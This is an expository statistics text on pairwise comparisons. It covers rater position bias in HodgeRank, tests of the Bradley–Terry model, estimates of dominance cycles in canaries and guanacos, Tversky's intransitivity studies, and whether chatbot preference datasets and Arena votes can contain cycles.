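Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) studied position bias separately in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, using a model without personal scores. They wanted no more than about 10% of the flagged raters to be unbiased. Their method gives each rater a second, fake bias term that correlates with the rest of the data much as the real one does but has no effect on the votes. The number of fake terms that enter the model indicates how many real ones enter by chance. In simulations with 150 raters, 50 of them biased, the method found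 at least 48 of the biased raters on average, and about 10% to 13% of the raters it flagged were unbiased.

| Dataset | Flagged raters | Flagged raters who always clicked one side | Votes from all flagged raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 17 | 3 | 1,645 |
| Image quality, reference 1 | 20 | 13 | 835 |
| Colleges | 36 | 18 | 2,008 |

These raters could account for most of the gain on the image data. The 15 references received an average of about 3,470 votes each. If reference 1 received about that many, the 20 flagged raters cast about 24% of its votes. HodgeRank ignores which side an image was on, so it should mispredict about half of their votes, or 12% of the total. A model that always predicts "left" for these raters would be wrong on 22 of their 835 votes. The total improvement in the Bradley–Terry version is 11.6 percentage points, from 18.7% to 7.1%.

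In the college data, the 18 raters who always clicked one side cast 7.7% of the votes. By the same reasoning, they could account for up to 3.8 points of the 5.5-point improvement in predictions, so the improvement is weak evidence that raters differ in taste.

Removing the bias can still improve the common ranking. In the age data, where the true ages are known, the correction brought several photographs of people close in age nearer to their true order. Xu and colleagues make this comparison only for selected photographs, so it doesn't show how much the whole ranking improved.

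Flagging raters simply for clicking left too often wouldn't work as well. In a fourth dataset, on how difficult texts are to read, two raters clicked left on all six of their pairs. The first agreed with the common ranking on five pairs and the second on only three. The method flagged only the second rater, because the first rater's clicks were mostly what a careful rater would have chosen.

The linear model also makes these raters appear to have unusual taste in addition to a position bias. To fit a rater who always clicks left, it has to predict +1 for every pair, however large the gap in common scores. It can do this only by setting the bias to 1 and giving the rater personal deviations that cancel the common scores. On reference 1, nine of the first ten raters to receive personal scores had clicked one side almost every time.

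The Bradley–Terry version avoids this because a large bias alone pushes the predicted chance of a left click close to 100% on every pair. Raters who click at random are harder to deal with. Their votes fit personal scores that are all equal, so the model treats someone who ignores the images the same as someone who looks carefully and sees no difference.

### Too few votes to tell

In the college data, only seven of the 340 raters had personal scores when cross-validation stopped the algorithm. Xu and colleagues explain that some of the other 333 also seemed to deviate strongly from the common ranking, but had cast too few votes for reliable estimates. In the follow-up, the linear version gave personal scores to nine raters, and the Bradley–Terry version gave them to more.

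The average rater cast 26 votes, while 261 colleges form 33,930 pairs. If the pairs are random, 26 of them almost certainly form no loop, so some set of personal scores will fit the rater's votes exactly, whatever they are, and the fit is not evidence of the rater's taste. The common scores and the penalty keep the model from fitting every rater perfectly.

When a rater casts few votes, chance disagreements can also look like dissent. Suppose a rater shares everyone else's taste and has a 75% chance of agreeing with the common ranking on each vote. If the rater casts five votes, there is about a 10% chance that most of them contradict the ranking. About 35 of 340 such raters would therefore look like dissenters, but practically none would if each cast 50 votes.

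Position bias is just as hard to recognise in a short record, because even a careful rater who has cast only one vote has chosen the same side 100% of the time. Of the 36 flagged college raters, one had cast a single vote and another only two.

One remedy is to estimate fewer terms per rater. For a set of film ratings, the follow-up describes each film by 18 genres and estimates how much each user's taste for those genres deviates from the average. This helps only to the extent that people's tastes follow genres. In a test using only pairs with at least one film missing from the training data, the common scores mispredicted 43.6% of preferences, while the Bradley–Terry version with personal terms mispredicted 32.8%.

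Chatbot data are a harder case because raters mostly see different answers. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate shared from personal preferences in two chatbot datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. They represent each answer by a language model's internal state and learn a few directions in it that help predict preferences. Each rater's weights on these directions are the sum of a shared part and a personal part.

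The Community Alignment analysis used 200 raters, with a median of 225 pairs each. The shared part raised accuracy on new pairs to about 67%, from 64% with an existing reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error. For new raters with only five pairs each, adding a personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. On PRISM, the personal part brought no reliable gain either.

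The method can detect personal preferences if they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of pairs per rater. They don't rule out real differences between raters that are weaker or that the language model represents in another way.

### If dissent is common

Mixed-effects HodgeRank also assumes that only a small group of raters has personal preferences. Suppose 60% of raters share one set of scores and 40% share another. Ordinary HodgeRank would average the two sets. The penalty in the mixed-effects model favours giving everyone the larger group's scores and adding deviations for every member of the smaller group, so the result looks like a consensus with many exceptions rather than two groups. Because the penalty treats each rater separately, the model does not show that the exceptions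 agree with one another.

The simulation in the original paper only partly tests this assumption. Xu and colleagues gave each of 500 raters a 40% chance of having personal deviations, so a large minority probably had them. But the deviations were small, with a standard deviation of at most 0.3, compared with 1 for the common scores, so the simulation didn't include large groups with opposite views.

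The follow-up estimates preferences for groups, but only for groups chosen in advance. In the film data, farmers, artists and tradesmen differed most from the common taste, while homemakers, writers and self-employed people differed least. The 420 users span 21 occupations, an average of only 20 users each, so these differences may depend on a few individuals.

The age data show why an analyst's treatment of the exceptions matters. One rater's ranking was almost the reverse of the common one, perhaps because the rater was picking the younger person. Xu and colleagues recommend removing such raters. But the common ranking also wrongly put a 46-year-old above a 51-year-old, and another rater who deviated strongly from it got that pair right. An analyst can settle such cases by checking the true ages, but has no correct answers to check when raters judge the appeal of a college.

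There may also be no clear line between ordinary raters and exceptions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much raters' judgements varied within a theme in PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, and found a continuous range rather than separate groups of good and bad raters. If differences in taste are also a matter of degree, the number of raters with personal scores depends largely on how many votes each rater cast and when the algorithm stopped.

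## Animal contests: telling real cycles from noise

Contests between animals can form real cycles, even though there is no rater whose taste could affect the results. Strang and colleagues report that among side-blotched lizards, orange-throated males usually defeat the smaller blue-throated males, which defeat the still smaller yellow-throated males. The yellow-throated males resemble females and defeat the orange-throated ones by sneaking into their territories. Many ecologists suspect that cycles like this help species coexist, but the evidence is disputed, partly because noise in the records can look like a cycle.

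The same methods apply to animal fights. The items are animals, an edge joins two animals that fought, and each fight counts as one vote for the winner.

### Residuals without a cycle

Preferences decided by coin toss leave a large residual, as in the earlier example with ten items. The residual's expected share of the noise is the number of independent cycles divided by the number of edges. When raters compare all pairs of n items, the gradient component has n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 dimensions, so the residual's expected share is 1 − 2/n, or 87.5% for 16 items.

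Filling in missing pairs with random results has a similar effect. Earlier simulations found that this overestimates how cyclic a competition is. Strang and colleagues explain that this happens because each added edge creates a new loop, and most of the added noise goes into the loops.

A perfectly consistent rater leaves a residual too, if each vote counts as +1 or −1. The earlier formula for its size follows from the scores. The item in place k wins n − k comparisons and loses k − 1, so its HodgeRank score is (n + 1 − 2k)/n. On a complete graph, the squared size of the gradient component is n times the sum of the squared scores, which comes to (n² − 1)/3. The whole flow has a squared size of n(n − 1)/2, because each pair contributes 1. Dividing the two gives a gradient share of 2(n + 1)/(3n) and leaves an inconsistency share of

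(n − 2)/(3n)

For 16 items this is 29%, although the rater never contradicts the ranking.

Both results fit a more general theorem from Strang and colleagues. Suppose each competitor's traits are drawn at random from the same distribution, and each edge value depends only on the traits of the two competitors. The expected cyclic part, divided by the expected total, is then

(1 − 2ρ) · (independent cycles / edges)

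where ρ is the correlation between one competitor's results against two different opponents. It lies between 0 and 1/2.

| Edge values | ρ | Cyclic part, 16 items |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0 | 87.5% |
| Votes of one consistent rater, as +1 or −1 | 1/3 | 29% |
| Differences between scores | 1/2 | 0% |

The consistent rater's value of 1/3 comes from picking three items at random and comparing the first with each of the others. Two thirds of the time, the first item is the best or worst of the three, so it wins both comparisons or loses both. The other third of the time, it ranks in the middle, so it wins one and loses one.

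Rock-paper-scissors also has a ρ of 0, since each choice beats one of the others and loses to one. In a large group of competitors who each always play one of the three, the inconsistency share would be about as high as for coin tosses. Telling the two apart takes repeated contests, in which noise averages out while a real cycle persists. A small group may also not contain a cycle. If three competitors each pick one of the three choices at random, 21 of the 27 possible combinations lack at least one choice and so have no cycle.

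### How much of the video residual is noise

In the video votes for reference 1, 32 raters judged each of 120 pairs. The squared margins summed to 56.9, with a residual of 9.3. For a pair with margin m, an unbiased estimate of the sampling variance is (1 − m²)/31, which adds up to (120 − 56.9)/31, or about 2.0, over all pairs. On a complete graph of 16 items, 87.5% of the noise falls in the residual, so noise accounts for roughly 1.8 of the 9.3. This noise contribution would typically vary by only about 0.3, so it can't account for the other 7.5.

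This calculation treats the errors on different pairs as independent, which isn't quite true because each rater voted on many pairs. A rater with unusual but consistent taste shifts several edge values in a pattern that scores can partly reproduce, so more of the noise ends up in the gradient component. The true figure is therefore more likely below 1.8 than above it.

Some of the remaining 7.5 must come from the margin scale. Thurstone's model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. If the quality of the 16 versions followed a normal distribution, and the votes followed Thurstone's model with preferences as strong as those observed, ρ would be about 0.467. The residual would then be about 3.2 by the theorem, even without noise or cycles. That leaves a little over 4, or about 8% of the flow, for real structure such as the conflicting votes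 on version 7. This split is rough because it depends on the assumed distribution of quality.

### Testing the Bradley–Terry model

Few people expect their data to be random, so beating the coin-toss baseline is not very informative. It is more useful to compare the observed misfit with the misfit that would arise if the Bradley–Terry model were true.

The standard deviance test checks whether cycles in the data are real or just noise. It computes the likelihood of the data twice, once with each pair's observed win rate and once with the best Bradley–Terry scores, and doubles the difference between the logarithms. If the Bradley–Terry model is true and there is enough data, the result follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom, and therefore mean, equal the number of independent cycles.

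The original votes in the earlier five-item example have two independent cycles and a deviance of 7.6. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, a deviance that high would occur only about 2% of the time. The votes therefore fit the model poorly, even though their inconsistency share is just under 20%, well below the third expected from coin tosses.

The test is unreliable when there are few contests per pair. In *Systemic Testing on Bradley-Terry Model against Nonlinear Ranking Hierarchy*, Shev, Fujii and colleagues (2014) simulated contests among ten competitors who followed the Bradley–Terry model. They also tried their own test, which uses chains of wins (A beat B, and B beat C) to estimate each pair's win probability without assuming scores. It measures how far these estimates are from the Bradley–Terry ones, then simulates data from the fitted model to estimate how large a difference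 chance would produce. The table shows how often each test wrongly rejected the model. The intended rate was apparently 10%.

| Contests | Deviance test | Simulation-based test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 18% |
| 500 | 20% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 12% | 10% |

Shev and colleagues applied their test to the 2,430 games of the 2011 Major League Baseball season and to 4,565 aggressive encounters among 95 rhesus macaques. The test did not reject the null hypothesis for baseball (p = 0.93), but most of the estimated win probabilities were between 0.4 and 0.6, so weak cycles would have been hard to detect. It rejected the null hypothesis for the macaques (p = 0.01), which researchers had expected because macaques compete both within and between families. But 95 animals form 4,465 pairs, so there was only about one encounter per pair, and the simulations suggest that even the newer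 test rejects too often with so little data.

The Bradley–Terry model fits another of their examples well, although they present it as a clear violation of the model. The data are citation counts between four statistics journals, with each citation counting as a win for the cited journal. *Biometrika* beat the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* (JASA) by 498 to 320, and JASA beat *Communications in Statistics* by 813 to 68. Multiplying these odds predicts that *Biometrika* should beat *Communications in Statistics* by 18.6 to 1, and the actual count of 730 to 33 is 22.1 to 1. For all four journals together, the misfit is about 4.6 with three independent cycles, and chance alone would produce a larger misfit about one time in five.

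*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) concludes that one can test the model under conditions similar to those needed to estimate its scores, so testing need not take much more data than ranking. But rejecting the model doesn't show where it fails to fit or whether the misfit is large enough to form a cycle.

### Estimating the cycles

Okahara and colleagues therefore estimate the cyclic part along with the scores. In their model, each pair has a true log-odds of winning, which is the sum of three flows:

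log-odds of i beating j = score difference + cyclic flow + effect of the pair's known attributes

An attribute could be the sex of the two animals or whether they are mates. Attributes may explain part of the hierarchy and part of the cycles, so the model keeps the other two flows at right angles to the attribute flow. This assigns everything the attributes can explain to the attribute flow.

Ten animals have nine independent score differences but 36 independent cycles. Without some restriction, the cyclic flow would reproduce every observed win rate, including the noise. The Bayesian model discourages this with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before the data come in. Each coefficient of the cyclic flow has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ · λ, where all the coefficients share τ and each has its own λ.

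Statisticians call this a horseshoe prior. If the data contain little sign of cycles, τ becomes small and pulls every coefficient towards zero. A coefficient with strong support can avoid this shrinkage if its λ is large. Weak cycles shrink almost, but never exactly, to zero.

Fitting the model produces thousands of draws from the posterior distribution, which describes which values are plausible given the data. Each draw is a set of log-odds, one for each pair. The Hodge decomposition splits each draw into gradient and curl, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the split is.

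### A probability for each kind of transitivity

The draws also show how likely the three forms of stochastic transitivity are. Suppose i beats j with log-odds of 1.0 (73% of the time) and j beats k with log-odds of 0.4 (60%). The Bradley–Terry model requires i to beat k with log-odds of exactly 1.4 (80%). The three forms of transitivity allow some curl:

| Form | Lowest log-odds for i over k | Largest curl allowed |
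|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.0 (73%) | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 0.4 (60%) | 1.0 |
| Weak | 0 (50%) | 1.4 |

Okahara and colleagues check these limits on every triangle in every draw. The probability of weak transitivity is the share of draws in which all triangles pass, and they calculate the probabilities of the other two forms the same way. If weak transitivity fails, no ranking agrees with all the pairwise directions.

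A draw fails a transitivity condition if even one triangle violates it. Strong transitivity is especially easy to violate because the largest curl it allows is the smaller of the two log-odds. If j and k are almost equal, that limit is close to zero and even a tiny curl exceeds it. A low probability of strong transitivity is therefore weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. The model always gets a probability of zero because the curl in a draw is never exactly zero, so assessing it requires choosing a curl small enough to ignore.

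### Simulations with known cycles

In their main simulation, Okahara and colleagues generated 20 contests for each of the 45 pairs of ten items. They varied how much of the flow was explained by three known attributes and repeated each setting 100 times. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained a pair's true log-odds, averaged over the settings.

| Model | Intervals containing the truth | Average width |
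|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 36% | 0.78 |
| Older model that groups pairs by their departure from Bradley–Terry | 67% | 1.01 |
| Gradient and curl | 93% | 1.74 |
| Gradient, curl and attributes | 92% | 1.45 |

The Bradley–Terry intervals were narrow and usually wrong. Adding attributes made the intervals narrower with little loss of accuracy, mostly by reducing uncertainty about the curl. The two new models took about 1.3 seconds to fit, compared with more than ten minutes for the older model.

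The results were worse with 30 items, which give 406 independent cycles. When the contests were also close to even, the 95% intervals for the curl contained the true value only 80% of the time in the model with attributes and 87% in the model without them.

These simulations favour the new models because the data came from the full model and always contained large cycles. The attributes were random numbers, so about 80% of their effect in the main simulation was cyclic. With the rest of the curl included, cycles made up about 53% to 77% of the flow on average. None of the simulations started from a true Bradley–Terry model, so they don't show how often the method would report a cycle where there is none.

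### Canaries and guanacos

Okahara and colleagues then fitted the model to two sets of animal contests. The first, which Shoemaker published in 1939, covers fights among five male and five female canaries between June 1936 and March 1937. The second covers a family group of guanacos, wild relatives of the llama, with one adult male and eight adult females. The guanaco analysis used no attributes.

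| | Canaries | Guanacos |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | 9 |
| Contests | 10,693 | 503 |
| Contests per pair, on average | 238 | 14 |
| Gradient share | 57% | 95% |
| Curl share | 43% | 5% |
| Probability of strong transitivity | 0% | 4% |
| Probability of at least moderate transitivity | 0% | 34% |
| Probability of at least weak transitivity | 0% | 63% |

The canaries are clearly intransitive in the pooled record. Every posterior draw violated weak transitivity, and the curl share was about 43% under all nine versions of the prior. With 238 fights per pair, ordinary sampling noise is too small to explain the intransitivity.

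Part of the cycle has a biological explanation. Shoemaker observed that males generally dominated females, but a female tended to dominate her own mate in the breeding season. In the model, being male adds 1.77 to the log-odds of beating a female, which on its own means winning about 85% of the time. Being her mate subtracts 1.94, which makes the male slightly less likely to win than the female.

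This rule alone creates cycles. Female a15 was mated with male a55, and female a17 with male a39. Under the rule, a15 beats her mate a55, a55 beats the other female a17, a17 beats her mate a39, and a39 beats a15. The fights also contain a shorter, strongly supported cycle in which a15 beat a55, a55 beat a39, and a39 beat a15.

Sex and mating explain 82% of the gradient component but only 34% of the curl. The remaining curl is spread across the flock, including pairs of the same sex. Some of it may come from pooling ten months of fights. If a15 and a55 fought mostly in the breeding season, but a15 and a39 mostly outside it, the pooled results could form a cycle even though the flock had a clear hierarchy at any given time. Okahara and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't detect changes in dominance over time, which may end up in either component. The model also treats fights as independent.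 If a bird that had just lost was more likely to lose again, the model understates the uncertainty in its results.

The guanaco data are too sparse to show whether the females have a consistent ranking. The probability of weak transitivity is 63%, so a consistent ranking is plausible but far from certain. This figure also depends on the prior, ranging from 56% to 68% across the nine versions. The 4% probability of strong transitivity is not very informative, because several females were nearly evenly matched.

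Some conclusions are possible without a full ranking. Okahara and colleagues divide the animals into ordered blocks and rank two animals only if every animal in the higher block probably beats every animal in the lower one. The guanaco male ranks below all the females, with a probability of at least 87.5% for each pair. If at most 0.1% of the claims are expected to be wrong, all ten canaries fall into one block, so they have no ranking. A list of the well-supported pairwise directions is more useful for the canaries because it can include cycles.

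### Pairs that never met

The model has no harmonic component because it assigns a true log-odds to every pair of animals, whether or not they fought. This makes the underlying graph complete, so triangles fill all its loops.

For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with log-odds of 1, and the other two pairs never meet. In the observed graph, this flow is entirely harmonic. In the model, A and C also have some unknown log-odds, but this value cancels when the curls of the triangles A, B, C and A, C, D are added, so the curls always sum to 4. A, C and D form a cycle if A would beat C, and A, B and C form one if C would beat A. We can therefore infer from the data that there is a cycle of three, but not which one it is.

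The model has to extrapolate for the missing pairs. An animal's results against others give some information about its strength, which helps in estimating the scores, but fights between other animals give little information about a cycle that runs through an untested pair. The estimate of the cyclic part therefore comes largely from the prior, which favours the absence of cycles.

In simulations with 20 items and no attributes, the 95% intervals for missing pairs were about 3.5 wide when half the pairs were missing. Centred on zero, an interval that wide runs from a 15% to an 85% chance of winning. Observing more of the other pairs hardly improved the curl estimates for the missing ones. Okahara and colleagues found that attributes narrowed the intervals, provided that the attributes' effects could be estimated from the observed pairs.

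The assumption is reasonable for animals that share a cage and could fight at any time. It is harder to justify for versions of two different videos, because it isn't clear what choosing the better version would mean.

### Is any one person intransitive?

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s over whether individuals have cyclic preferences. The best-known evidence comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered students pairs of lotteries from a set of five, in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. Suppose a student ignores small differences in the chance of winning and picks the bigger prize, but picks the safer lottery when the difference is large. The student will then prefer each lottery to its slightly safer neighbour but the safest to the riskiest, which completes a cycle.

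*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in detail. Tversky first tested 18 students and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Those eight then judged each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. Tversky reported that five of them significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Because he had selected the eight on their earlier choices, this doesn't mean that five in eight people are intransitive.

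Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that such a violation doesn't prove that a person's preferences are cyclic. Their example is a dissertation adviser who always picks the meeting place closest to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings, so she ranks the places A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday and C, A, B on Friday. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, which is Condorcet's paradox with days in place of raters.

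They propose a different test. If a person always chooses according to some ranking, but the ranking can change from one occasion to the next, then whenever the ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z. The three choice rates must therefore satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

On the margin scale, these triangle inequalities mean that no triangle may have a curl above 1 in either direction. The adviser's margins are one third each, so her curl is exactly 1 and she satisfies them. Another adviser chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 70% of the time. These choices contain no majority cycle, but their curl is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

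The same limit applies to a group of raters with consistent rankings, if they all vote on every pair. Of the 35 triangles among the seven video versions listed earlier, only two exceed it. The larger of the two, for versions 7, 10 and 11, has a curl of 1.25, which is within about one standard error of the limit. The votes are therefore compatible with raters who each have a consistent ranking, even though no single set of scores fits all the votes.

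Regenwetter and colleagues also criticise studies that simply count cycles. Suppose a person compares every pair of 102 objects, numbered 0 to 101, and chooses the higher number every time but once. If the exception is choosing 0 over 2, there is one cycle of three objects. If it is choosing 0 over 101, there are 100 such cycles, although in both cases reversing one choice would give a perfect ranking. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) raise a related objection in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain study by Kalenscher and colleagues that used its own index of intransitivity. The index was not based on a model of choice, so Brown and colleagues reclassified the participants using weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of rankings.

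Tversky's eight students show how much depends on the test:

| Analysis | Criterion | Students who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985, correcting an error in Tversky's test | Weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, with newer methods | Weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | Mixture of rankings | at most 2 |
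| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014, with Bayesian methods | Weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014, with Bayesian methods | Mixture of rankings | 3 |

Twenty choices per pair are too few to rule out any of these answers. If a student's true rate is 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, enough to create or hide a majority.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations of the triangle inequalities only about as often as a test with a 5% error rate would produce by chance. Ranyard and colleagues analyzed Tversky's data and four replications and reached a different conclusion. They fitted two models that can produce cycles, one based on thresholds like the student's rule above and one that weighs differences in the chance of winning against differences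 in prize. For two thirds of the participants whose choices these models could predict, a version that violates weak transitivity fitted best. Earlier Bayesian analyses of the same experiments had found strong evidence against the mixture of rankings for about a quarter of participants.

The two conclusions partly answer different questions. A person's choices can pass the triangle inequalities and still come from a rule that produces cycles, because the inequalities rule out only data that no mixture of rankings could explain. The evidence for real individual cycles is strongest for a minority of people choosing among lotteries designed to produce them, so it is a poor guide to how common cycles are in everyday judgements. Asking people for all three choices on the same occasion, and repeating this on other days, would be a more direct test. The adviser's choices would form a consistent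 ranking each day, while a person with a cyclic rule would keep producing the same cycle.

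## Chatbot training data: which datasets can show a cycle at all

Tversky's students judged every pair of lotteries, so their choices could form cycles. Most of the data used to train reward models can't contain cycles. Raters compare chatbot answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own separate piece of the comparison graph, and a cycle needs at least three compared pairs within one piece.

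### Loops per prompt

Many preference datasets contain two answers per prompt. With 10,000 prompts, the graph has 10,000 edges, 20,000 items and 10,000 connected components, so the number of independent cycles is 10,000 − 20,000 + 10,000 = 0. The inconsistency share is therefore 0% however the raters judge the answers, and having more raters compare the same pairs adds no cycles.

A reward model trained on such data will still mispredict some choices, because it has to compute all the scores from the text with a single network. Since the data has no cycles within a prompt, these errors must have other causes, such as careless raters, too little data or a weak network.

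If raters compare all pairs of k answers, each prompt has (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 independent cycles. The table covers the case where one rater votes once on every pair and each vote counts as +1 or −1.

| Answers | Pairs | Independent cycles | Inconsistency share, consistent rater | Inconsistency share, coin tosses | Chance that coin tosses form no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
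| 3 | 3 | 1 | 11% | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 17% | 50% | 38% |
| 7 | 21 | 15 | 24% | 71% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 36 | 28 | 26% | 78% | under 0.001% |

With three answers, someone who clicks at random looks perfectly consistent three times out of four. With seven, this almost never happens.

### Rankings, ratings and "pick the best"

Collecting more answers per prompt helps reveal cycles only if raters compare the pairs directly. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs and 28 independent cycles, but every pair follows the ranking, so one rater's data can't contain a majority cycle. An analyst who didn't know that the pairs came from a ranking would still find an inconsistency share of 26% and might mistake it for contradictory preferences.

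Ratings have the same effect, because pairs made from one set of scores can't form a cycle. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, notes that UltraFeedback relies on ratings by GPT-4 and HelpSteer on mean scores. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, has at least five language models judge every pair of selected answers. It then computes an overall score for each answer and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred, which removes any cycles from the final labels.

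The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses votes on Reddit comments. As *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains, a comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. These pairs can't form a cycle either.

Asking raters to pick the best of several answers rules out even more cycles. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters see four answers and pick one. Suppose several raters judge the same four answers, and n(A) of them pick A while n(B) pick B. Pairing each chosen answer with the three rejected ones gives n(A) votes for A over B and n(B) for B over A. The log-odds of A over B are therefore log n(A) − log n(B), a difference between two scores. If every answer gets at least one vote, the pooled data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and can't show a cycle, no matter what the raters would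 have said about the other pairs.

When several raters judge responses to the same prompt, their rankings or ratings can still form a majority cycle if pooled as votes, as in Condorcet's paradox. A dataset can show this only if it records each rater's judgements, because averaging the ratings removes the cycle.

These formats are common in the RLHFlow mix, a popular training set of about 796,000 pairs. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists its sources. UltraFeedback, SHP and HelpSteer, which are all based on ratings or comment scores, supply 59% of the pairs. Another 14% come from HH-RLHF, in which raters chose between two answers.

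### How the datasets were collected

The largest recent collection of human judgements, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), has 1.3 million pairs of long answers to 300,000 questions, or more than four pairs per question. But two of its three sources, early Chatbot Arena votes and LFQA Eval, contained only about 53,000 pairs between them, so at least 96% of the pairs come from SHP-2, a larger version of SHP that also infers preferences from comment scores and dates.

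MultiPref comes closer to allowing cycles. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as 10,461 pairs over 5,323 prompts, with two experts and two crowdworkers judging each pair. That averages about two pairs per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. Since every prompt has at least one pair, fewer than half could have three or more.

MT-Bench, an older test set, is better suited to showing cycles. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of AI-judged rankings, uses 1,689 human votes from MT-Bench on answers by six models to 80 prompts. The six answers to each prompt form 15 pairs and ten independent cycles, so cycles are possible if the votes cover enough pairs. But the 1,200 possible pairs average only about 1.4 votes each, so a single careless vote can create a cycle.

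| Dataset | Answers per prompt | Raters | Method | Can a cycle appear within a prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA-HP-1M (2026) | 2 or more | mostly Reddit and Stack Exchange users | mostly comment scores | not in at least 96% of pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 2 | at least 3 per pair | direct choice, with strength | no |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 4 | 1 or more | pick the best | no |
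| Arena 140k (2025) | 2 | 1 | direct choice | no |
| MultiPref (2025) | 2 or more | 4 per pair | direct choice, with strength | only with three or more pairs |
| PRISM (2024) | 2 to 4 | 1 | ratings | no |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 2 | 3 to 5 per pair | ratings | no |
| MT-Bench (2023) | 6 | about 1.4 votes per pair | direct choice | yes |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 4 | GPT-4 | ratings | no |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 4 to 9 | mostly 1 | ranking | not within one rater's ranking |
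| HH-RLHF (2022) | 2 | 1 | direct choice | no |
| SHP (2022) | 2 or more | Reddit users | comment scores | no |

None of the newer datasets has both several answers per prompt and direct comparisons of every pair. This is reasonable for training, since a fixed budget covers more prompts if each gets only one comparison. But it means a reward model's training data usually can't show whether a single score per answer adequately describes the raters' preferences.

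### Arena votes, grouped by model

An analyst can create loops by changing what counts as an item, for example from individual answers to the models that wrote them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes are isolated edges when grouped by prompt, but grouping them by model joins them into a connected graph. Arena's leaderboard gives each model in this graph a Bradley–Terry score.

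*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Excluding ties, 2,650 pairs of models have at least 50 votes each. The graph of these pairs has at least 2,522 independent cycles, and the pairs average about 430 votes each.

The cycles in this graph have a different meaning, though. If the models rank differently on coding, writing and mathematics, the pooled votes can form a cycle even though one score per model fits the votes within each topic. This is Condorcet's paradox with topics in place of raters. Differences between visitors can also produce cycles, as can differences in date, since visitors may have compared one pair of models in spring and another in autumn.

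Voters' habits also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) attributes part of a rise in "both are bad" votes on Arena to more demanding voters. In its data, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. If an analyst counts both kinds of vote as half a win for each model, pairs compared later will have smaller margins, which can leave a residual even if nobody's preferences changed.

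### Majority cycles between models

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) tests seven win-rate tables for cycles. Five come from Arena and two from a similar project for image and video generators.

| Votes on | Majority cycle? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text, five models | no | |
| Search, Arena | no | |
| Image understanding, Arena | yes | Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash |
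| Image generation, Arena | yes | B beats D, D beats C, C beats B (anonymised models) |
| Text, early Arena votes | yes | RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B, GPT4All-13B-Snoozy |
| Video generation | yes | AnimateDiff, VideoCrafter2, T2V-Turbo |
| Image generation, second source | no | |

They conclude that violations of transitivity are quite common in real preference data. But in every table, one model beat all the others, so the cycles never affected first place.

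The cycle in the Arena image-generation data is also very weak. B beat D and D beat C with 52% of the votes each, and C beat B with 51%. The full table covers all 28 pairs of eight models, so one can compute the HodgeRank scores from it. If every pair has equal weight, the inconsistency share on the margin scale is about 1.5%, compared with 75% for coin tosses. The scores put the three models in the order B, D, C, with B only 0.015 above C, while model A leads B by more than 0.2.

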